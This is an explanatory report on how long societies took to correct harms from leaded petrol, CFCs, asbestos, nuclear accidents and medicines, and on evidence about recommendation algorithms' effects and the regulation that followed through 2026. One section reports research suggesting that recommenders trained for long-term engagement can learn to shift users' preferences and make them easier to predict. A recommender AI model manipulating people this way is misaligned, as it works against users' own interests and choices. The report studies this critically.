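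Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, but governments dealt with these much faster. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for more than 40 years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that they would destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere.

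With ozone depletion, scientists had a theory of the cause before anyone had noticed the harm. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause was fully established, while researchers were still analysing the decisive measurements over Antarctica.

A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. But having a substitute does not fully explain how quickly a harm was corrected, since lead had one too. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend of petrol and alcohol, and praised the fuel. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed. CFC makers could expect to sell the replacements themselves, but the companies selling lead had less to gain from alcohol because anyone could make it.

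The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty. Asbestos also remains in old buildings, and mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain two decades after the ban. For persistent harms like these, multiplying users by years until correction leaves out the later effects of past exposure.

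According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), which cite UNEP, action on CFCs from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much CFC people would otherwise have used, but they show why a 13-year delay between hypothesis and treaty was much better than a 50-year one.

### What nuclear accidents changed

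Reactor accidents are noticed quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission reported within seven months, and the American nuclear regulator published a plan of reforms in May 1980. It is harder to tell whether such reforms worked.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) compiled accidents at nuclear sites around the world and estimated the cost of each. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s onwards. The rate dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986, then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost of an accident fell by more than two-thirds after Three Mile Island.

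In a draft of the paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) suggest that the median fell because of reforms such as control-room simulators for each plant and new emergency instructions. They add that operators may also have begun reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median even if plants were no safer.

The reforms did not get rid of the very large accidents. In the data since 1980, the chance that an accident costs more than some amount x is roughly proportional to

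x^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6.

A nuclear accident ten times as expensive as another is only three to four times as rare. With costs distributed this way, the average cost is mathematically infinite unless something caps the damage, so one or two disasters account for most of the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

Wheatley and colleagues say that this extreme pattern emerged after Three Mile Island, and their draft raises the possibility that better control suppresses small accidents but leads to larger ones. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from so few disasters. There were far fewer reactors before 1980, so there was less opportunity for a Chernobyl. It is safer to conclude that the industry learned to have fewer and cheaper ordinary accidents, with no sign in the data up to Fukushima that it had learned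 to prevent the worst ones.

Nuclear disasters are so rare that such learning would be hard to detect anyway. Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked only at accidents in which a reactor core melted, and estimated one for every 3,704 years of reactor operation. They found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. With about 390 reactors running, their rate implies roughly one meltdown every ten years, so even if engineers had halved the risk, the improvement could take decades to detect. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* and calls this record very successful. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, which is lower than Rose and Sweeting's rate but of the same order of magnitude.

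According to the University of Sussex's summary of the research, Wheatley and colleagues did not compare nuclear power with other energy sources. Their findings therefore do not show that it is more dangerous than the alternatives.

### Common causes of delay, and false alarms

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Together they cover leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs. A chapter of the 2013 volume, *Science for precautionary decision-making*, repeats a judgement from the first volume that a lack of political will to act seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. The agency's *More or less precaution?* blames businesses that resist the short-term costs and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting a cause.

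Leaded petrol illustrates both a lack of trusted information and a reluctance to act, and shows how one can lead to the other. A government that declines to pay for independent research will lack trusted information for decades, and can then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to act. Scientists who tried to do this research lost contracts, as Henderson did in the 1920s and Patterson did in the 1960s after he refused money from Ethyl.

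The European Environment Agency chose cases in which the warnings proved right, so they can't show how often warnings are right. If experts had issued 1,000 warnings about new products and only 20 had been right, a book about those 20 would look much the same. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes the project's purpose as illustrating how damaging the neglect of precaution can be. However, the agency asked contributors to judge past decisions by the standards of the time, and edie reports that it looked for false alarms for the first volume but found none strong enough to include. The agency suggested sewage dumping in the North Sea and the Millennium Bug, a fault expected to crash computers in the year 2000, as candidates for later study.

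Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation to find cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a minor or nonexistent danger. They concluded that only four of the 88 cases they gathered were false alarms.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of checking but questioned the criteria, objecting that Hansen and colleagues had counted many highly uncertain risks as real. Better criteria would only partly solve this serious problem, because once a government has banned a product, people may never find out whether it would have hurt anyone. The review's 88 cases also came from complaints about overregulation, so it can show that critics often chose poor examples, but not what share of all warnings prove false.

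The selection objection therefore defeats any argument from these histories that regulators should heed every warning. It is a weaker objection to using them to measure lags, because measuring how long people take to stop a real harm requires studying harms that turned out to be real. But an agency collecting late lessons will pick the slow cases, so 72 years is not a typical figure. The study of medicines is a better guide to the typical lag, although it also leaves out harmful medicines that were never withdrawn.

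Correction was fastest when victims soon became visibly ill, and when someone already had the authority to stop the product. It was slowest when the harm built up gradually in people who had no reason to suspect it, and when the manufacturers paid for the research. The table gives each part's approximate length in years. The figures for medicines are medians, and the parts for CFCs and lead overlap.

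| Harm | Notice | Attribute | Decide | Carry out | What shortened or lengthened the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 42 (1923–65) | 14 (1965–79) | 11 (1965–76) | 19 (1976–95) | Gradual harm to everyone; industry-funded research; lawsuits. Catalytic converters helped |
| Leaded petrol, last country | As above | As above | As above | 45 (1976–2021) | Countries copied the correction slowly |
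| Asbestos, Britain | Inspectors' report in 1898 | 32 for lung scarring; 62 for mesothelioma | 1 for factory dust rules; 39 from the mesothelioma finding to the full ban | Old buildings still contain it | Illness decades after exposure; many trades; repeated disputes over safe use |
| CFCs | About 44 (1930–74), by theory | About 14 (1974–88) | 13 (1974–87) | 9 in rich countries; 23 elsewhere | Few manufacturers, with substitutes to sell. Ozone recovers only decades later |
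| Medicines launched after 1960 | 4 from launch to first report | 3 from first report to first withdrawal, all remaining parts together | Included in the 3 | Included in the 3 | Doctors publish side effects; regulators can revoke licences. Many countries never follow |
| Three Mile Island | Same day | Under 1 | Under 1 | Several years | Visible accident and an existing regulator. The risk of rare, very costly accidents remained |

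## What recommendation algorithms did and how this was established

Harm from recommendation algorithms is hard to trace for much the same reasons as harm from leaded petrol. Experiments have shown that the algorithms change what people see and how long they stay on a platform, and that the one on X, formerly Twitter, can shift users' political opinions. Researchers still disagree about whether the algorithms have made whole countries more polarised or teenagers more depressed.

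### How engagement ranking works

When someone opens a feed, the platform's software first gathers candidate posts. These come from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, from strangers whose posts appealed to similar people. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how likely this user is to take various actions on each post. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of action, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

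score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A recommendation algorithm puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Platforms then retrain its models on what users do next, so the algorithm learns from behaviour it has already influenced. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) call this a feedback loop in *Human-AI Coevolution* and point out that outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their models.

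Some of the weights in Facebook's algorithm became public through documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, took when she left. In 2016, Facebook had added five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to its "like" button. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the algorithm counted each reaction as five likes from 2017.

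Suppose Facebook can show a thousand people either of two posts. It predicts that a photograph of a friend's baby would get 200 likes and 10 "love" reactions, and that a false story about a local politician would get 50 likes and 50 "angry" reactions. The table shows each post's score under the weights Facebook used at different times, leaving out every other signal.

| Weights in likes | Baby photograph | False story |
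|---|---|---|
| 2017: every reaction 5 | 200 + 50 = 250 | 50 + 250 = 300 |
| 2018: every reaction 4 | 200 + 40 = 240 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| 2020, before September: every reaction 1.5 | 200 + 15 = 215 | 50 + 75 = 125 |
| From September 2020: angry 0, love 2 | 200 + 20 = 220 | 50 + 0 = 50 |

The false story ranks higher under the first two sets of weights, although fewer than half as many people respond to it. Replies could count for even more, up to 30 likes each. If ten of the thousand people argued about the false story in replies that each earned the maximum, it would gain 300 points and rank first even if angry reactions were worth nothing. An algorithm can therefore still reward provocation after one weight is set to zero.

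### Three years to change a number

Facebook gave reactions a high weight because people were posting and talking less, and it often gave new features high weights to encourage people to use them. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". An employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. By July staff were circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. It set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, after research showed that users disliked receiving angry reactions. According to Merrill and Oremus, the data scientists then found that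 people saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active on Facebook.

The problem took about three years to correct. Somebody suspected it almost at once, but confirming it took about two years, and deciding what to do took more than another year. Facebook already had two billion monthly users in 2017, so the delay meant at least six billion user-years of exposure, though the harm per user was presumably small.

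Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Post*'s headline singled out anger when the higher weight applied to all five reactions. This is a fair objection to the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger. In 2020 people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry". But the higher weight still favored posts that provoked strong feelings over posts that people merely liked.

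Facebook also had a system for demoting harmful posts, but it failed for some of the most prominent ones. The average post had a ranking score of a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A demotion that halved such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

### Watch time and "meaningful social interactions"

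YouTube's recommendations at first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people spent longer watching. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, later wrote that the number of views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss and set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

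Watch time shows better than a click whether somebody wanted a video, but it also rewards long conspiracy films that hold people's attention. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. By the end of the year it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. If the company's figure is roughly right, YouTube made a large change within a year, but it did so seven years after adopting watch time.

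Facebook's early algorithm maximised clicks, likes, comments and time spent, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would instead favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and relatives. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The new measure gave more weight to comments and replies, which people also write when they are arguing. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on Haugen's documents, that the change had encouraged divisive political posts. Facebook's researchers had heard complaints from political parties in Europe in 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm.

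Politicians have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But it suggests that an algorithm can affect people indirectly, by changing what politicians and publishers post. A person who switches to a chronological feed will still see those posts.

### Myanmar

The gravest accusation against Facebook concerns its role in the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. The mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users equated Facebook with the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective.

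Facebook agreed with a November 2018 report it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, which found that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

Neither inquiry separated the effect of engagement ranking from other causes. The UN mission asked for an independent examination of how far posts on Facebook had led to discrimination and violence. Much of the known failure was in moderation. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people who could speak Burmese were reviewing posts for the company. Army officers also ran propaganda pages, and they would have done so however Facebook ranked posts. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the algorithm had amplified the hatred. That is plausible, since angry posts scored well in 2017, but nobody has estimated how much violence a different feed would have prevented. The 2018 change to "meaningful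 social interactions" cannot have contributed to the attacks of 2017.

People could see the danger without studying the algorithm. Researchers and activists had been warning Facebook since 2013, and a false accusation of rape circulated on Facebook before a deadly riot in Mandalay in July 2014. Facebook removed the army chief's account in August 2018, four years after the riot and on the day the UN mission published its main findings.

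### Political attitudes in the 2020 American election

People who enjoy angry posts may choose to follow angry accounts, so a correlation between anger and social media use is weak evidence about the algorithm's effect. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to different feeds at random.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. More than 20,000 consenting users on each platform took part. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers showed some of them a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), on Facebook the share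 of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

The participants' political attitudes, including how much they disliked supporters of the other party (affective polarisation), didn't measurably change. Researchers in the same project also tried removing reshared posts and cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation.

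These experiments could detect effects as small as a few hundredths of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. The results therefore make it unlikely that changing one person's feed for three months during an election does much to that person's attitudes. They don't show what ten years of engagement ranking did to a whole country. Iyer notes that participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked.

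In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, it made 63 emergency changes to the feed that were intended to make unreliable news less prominent. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower between November 2020 and March 2021. They argued that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

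Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that if the emergency changes had cut such content by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. The real difference from 40.9% may be smaller, because the changes came nearly six weeks into the 13-week experiment. But the 24% and 40.9% figures use different definitions of untrustworthy content, and a surge of false election stories could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

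On these figures, the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. The emergency changes create a different problem for the finding about attitudes, because participants who kept the algorithm were using an unusually restrictive version of it for about half the experiment. A comparison with Facebook's everyday algorithm might have produced a different result.

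### Experiments on Twitter and X

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues ran a study without Twitter's cooperation. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users said that the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. They also wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, rating them 0.18 lower, though they slightly preferred its selection overall.

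This is good evidence that people click on things they would rather not see. It is much weaker evidence about lasting attitudes, because the researchers asked for reactions to individual tweets immediately after people had read them. Asking users what they want is only a partial solution. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But the new ranking mostly removed hostility aimed at the reader's own side, along with many of the tweets from the other side.

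Directly changing how much hostile content people see is a cleaner test of whether it affects their attitudes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

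The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others'. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with control groups, warmth rose by 2.11 degrees when people saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity.

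That comparison overstates how certain the effects are. The 95% confidence interval for the first ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect might be close to zero. While reading their feeds, people shown more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness, and people shown fewer reported less, but the final survey found no clear difference in either emotion. Still, showing people more hostile posts and showing them fewer moved their feelings in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were the cause, and most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

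Together, these two studies suggest that the algorithm selects hostile posts and that those posts make people more hostile, but a larger experiment found no such overall effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Neither feed changed affective polarisation. Timing may help explain the difference, since Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in the months before a presidential election. Their extension also changed only hostile posts, whereas switching feeds changes the other posts a person sees too.

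Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed opinions about policies and current events. People who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction overall. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

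Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This may be because people who turned it on began to follow conservative activists and kept following them. Their chronological feeds afterwards contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If that is the reason, experiments that switch an algorithm off will underestimate the effect it has already had. Repair would also be harder, because going back to the old feed would not reverse the change in people's opinions.

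The asymmetry could also arise because only 24% of participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, and people who seek it out may react differently from everyone else. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for personality. The experiment shows that a private company's ranking can influence political opinions. That matters equally whether opinions move towards conservative or liberal positions, and the conservative shift found here is not in itself a harm.

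An earlier experiment at Twitter, which Pedreschi and colleagues summarise, also found that the personalised feed amplified mainstream right-wing parties more than left-wing ones. It measured what people saw rather than what they came to believe. It predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, so his ownership cannot fully explain the tilt.

### Exposure to extreme material

Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. Many critics had earlier believed that YouTube led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" towards extremism. One of the studies, by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, tracked the browsing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020. It found that a small group watched extremist channels, and most of them already held strong racial or gender resentments.

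This is fairly strong evidence that the rabbit hole was not a common experience in 2020. But YouTube had changed its recommendations the year before, so the study can't show what the earlier algorithm did. To find that out, researchers would have needed similar records of what people saw in 2016, and few such records exist outside the company.

The evidence against Facebook's group recommendations is more direct. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, an internal presentation from 2016 attributed 64% of extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools. Some of those people would have found the groups anyway, but the figure gave Facebook good reason to investigate at the time.

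### Teenagers' mental health

The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who reported an episode of major depression in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. Social media and smartphones spread during the same years. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they caused much of the increase, especially among girls. In his account, they took time away from sleep and friends and encouraged girls to compare themselves with others.

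Some causal evidence supports him. In a 2022 study, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Researchers led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow paid adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Participants' emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram.

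Sceptics reply that such effects are too small to explain such a large rise in depression. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson reviewed 27 experiments and could not distinguish their average effect from zero. Haidt objects that the review mixed studies in which people gave up social media for a day, and may have missed it, with studies lasting several weeks, which tend to find benefits.

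Small average effects can hide serious harm to a minority. Harm to a whole group of friends may also go undetected, because a girl who leaves Instagram while her classmates stay may lose touch with them. These are reasonable objections to treating the sceptics' results as proof of safety, but they don't show that social media caused most of the rise.

Evidence that social media caused harm doesn't establish that the algorithm caused it. The college study covered a period before Facebook had a ranked news feed, so engagement ranking did not cause the harm to those students. The deactivation experiment removed the whole product, including messages from friends, so it couldn't isolate the effect of ranking. The feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X were done on adults, so they can't show what ranking does to a 13-year-old.

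Instagram's researchers wrote in 2019 that the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company later pointed out that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and it came from asking them what they thought the cause was. Experimenters could test the claim by giving teenagers different feeds, though it would be hard to justify showing some of them more harmful material.

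Harm is sometimes easier to trace in a single case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died by suicide in November 2017. Of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022, almost five years after her death, a coroner found that online material had contributed to it more than minimally, and that algorithms had supplied some of that material without her requesting it. The finding is good evidence that recommendations can harm a vulnerable child, but a single case can't show how often they do.

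### Whether recommenders make people more predictable

Stuart Russell goes further than these findings, claiming that maximising clicks changes users in ways that make their clicks easier to get. Whether an algorithm would do this depends partly on what its designers train it to maximise.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on either a gardening video or an angry political one, but each political video she watches makes her slightly more likely to click on the next. An algorithm trained only to predict the next click will score the two videos equally. One trained to maximise her clicks over a year will favour the political video, even if nobody intended this, because its training also rewards the later clicks.

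Simulations confirm that the mechanism can work. In 2022 Russell, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that recommenders trained for long-term engagement could learn to shift simulated users' preferences. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the process. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how users behave.

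Real platforms may have some of the same incentives even when their models predict only a user's next action. Companies test different versions of an algorithm and tend to keep the ones that bring people back, so they can end up selecting for long-term changes that no model was trained to cause. Google engineers have also reported using reinforcement learning, which can reward later effects, for recommendations on YouTube.

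The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the best field evidence for part of Russell's claim. X's algorithm changed whom people followed, and the change lasted, but the experiment didn't measure whether those people became easier to predict. The mismatch between what Twitter users clicked on and what they said they wanted could also come from an algorithm that exploits existing weaknesses without changing anyone. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that recommenders can change people, at least on X, but the claim that they make people more predictable remains a hypothesis.

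### Why attribution took more than a decade

By 2009, Facebook was using an algorithm to choose posts for its main feed. Guess and colleagues published their experiment 14 years later. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, and the study that found a lasting effect on opinions appeared in 2026. Facebook's staff took only about two years to connect angry reactions with misinformation, because they could see the data and run experiments whenever they liked. Outsiders usually needed the company's permission or had to build their own tools.

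Facebook's algorithm also kept changing while researchers studied it. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes took effect or what each one did. The letter by Bagchi and colleagues came out in *Science* on 26 September 2024 (Jackson 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*), four years after the experiment it criticised had begun. By then the algorithm had changed again, so even a perfect answer about 2020 would have been partly out of date.

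Researchers also had difficulty finding unexposed people to compare, as in Kehoe's studies of lead. A user with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes, and she may follow accounts it once recommended. Randomly assigning individuals to different feeds cannot remove that influence. Researchers would need to change the feeds of whole towns or countries, which only the platforms can do.

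Critics also tended to ask whether "the algorithm" was harmful, as though it had a single effect. It might plausibly worsen political hostility without sending many people to extremist channels, or hurt a few teenagers badly while leaving most unaffected. Testing each possibility requires different evidence. To study the feedback loop between users and the algorithm, Pedreschi and colleagues want records of what the algorithm recommended at each stage, how users responded, and how the company retrained the algorithm on those responses.

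## How society responded to recommendation algorithms

Platforms, legislators and courts began changing recommendation algorithms long before researchers agreed about the harm. Most changes were voluntary until 2021. By late 2026, Australia had barred children under 16 from having social media accounts, Britain and the European Union had binding rules, and Meta had agreed to pay American states up to $18 billion. The newest measures mostly protect children, and adults' feeds work much as they did before.

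### Voluntary changes and the 2021 disclosures

Facebook and YouTube could make changes to their algorithms soon after deciding to, but they could undo them just as easily. Facebook began reducing political content in its feed in February 2021. In January 2025 Meta reversed that policy and said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

Other changes did little because users had to opt in. In December 2021 Instagram launched "Take a Break", a reminder to close the app. Instagram's head promoted it publicly, but only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document later shown in court and reported in National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

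Frances Haugen's documents gave governments a reason to stop relying on voluntary changes. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles about them in September 2021. Facebook suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram two weeks later, and Haugen testified to the US Senate on 5 October. A group of states announced an investigation in November, and 29 states sued Meta in October 2023.

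Meta's internal documents were more useful in court than in science. Instagram's survey of teenage girls was weak evidence of harm, but the states also accused Meta of misleading the public about risks it knew of, and the company's own research was very good evidence of what it knew.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to children and elections. The European Commission can fine violators up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

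The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and one against Meta over children's safety that May. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. Neither company has to change anything until the Commission makes a final decision or accepts binding commitments.

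By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings that the law had been breached but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two are the online shops Temu and AliExpress, and the third is X, which was fined €120 million over misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers. The Commission says it must prove its cases carefully enough to survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

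In September 2026, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had acted faster. Eunews (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that the American case had taken three years and "will take effect in ten", while the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two. The comparison is unfair because, although the American payments run for ten years, most of the product changes are due within six months. The states also have an enforceable judgment after 34 months, while the Commission had only a preliminary finding after two years.

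### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch some videos without an account, so the law restricts personalised feeds more than it restricts content.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law took effect and three months after. The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5% (Given, *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban*). Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their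 wellbeing. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

These figures show that enforcement was weak. They provide little evidence about whether keeping children off social media would help them, because most of the children stayed on it. The government also said that platforms had removed more than five million under-16s' accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use, and the total is a poor guide to how many children left.

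In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports that in early November the government was still preparing an enforcement lawsuit, and that the High Court had heard a challenge from Reddit and a rights group but had not ruled. The regulator scheduled its 12-month survey for November and December 2026, so the results published so far cover only the first months of the ban.

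### The American trials and Meta's settlement

In January 2026 a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman went to trial in Los Angeles. The jury found that Meta and Google had harmed her with products designed to keep her hooked, and awarded her $6 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her just before the trial. In March a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from online predators. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) reports that New Mexico later won another $567 million to reduce the continuing harm.

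The larger group of states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta, which denies wrongdoing, settled the following week, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, within hours of receiving it. Meta has settled with 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, counting a separate deal with Texas. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too lenient.

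The $18 billion consists of up to $17.1 billion for the main group and just over $1 billion for Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Much of it may never be paid. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the sums in the court exhibits and finds that the main agreement guarantees about $12.2 billion over ten years. Another $5 billion depends largely on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions, and Meta keeps that money if they don't.

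The main changes apply to users under 18:

| Feature | Required change | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Meta's apps, excluding messages and videos of at least 22 minutes | A parent |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 am, except for messages and settings | A parent |
| Notifications | Mostly silent from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours | A parent, for school hours |
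| Like counts | Hidden by default | A parent |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | No longer available | Nobody |
| Main feed | Option of a chronological feed from accounts the user follows, with regular prompts | The teenager, unless a parent has chosen it |

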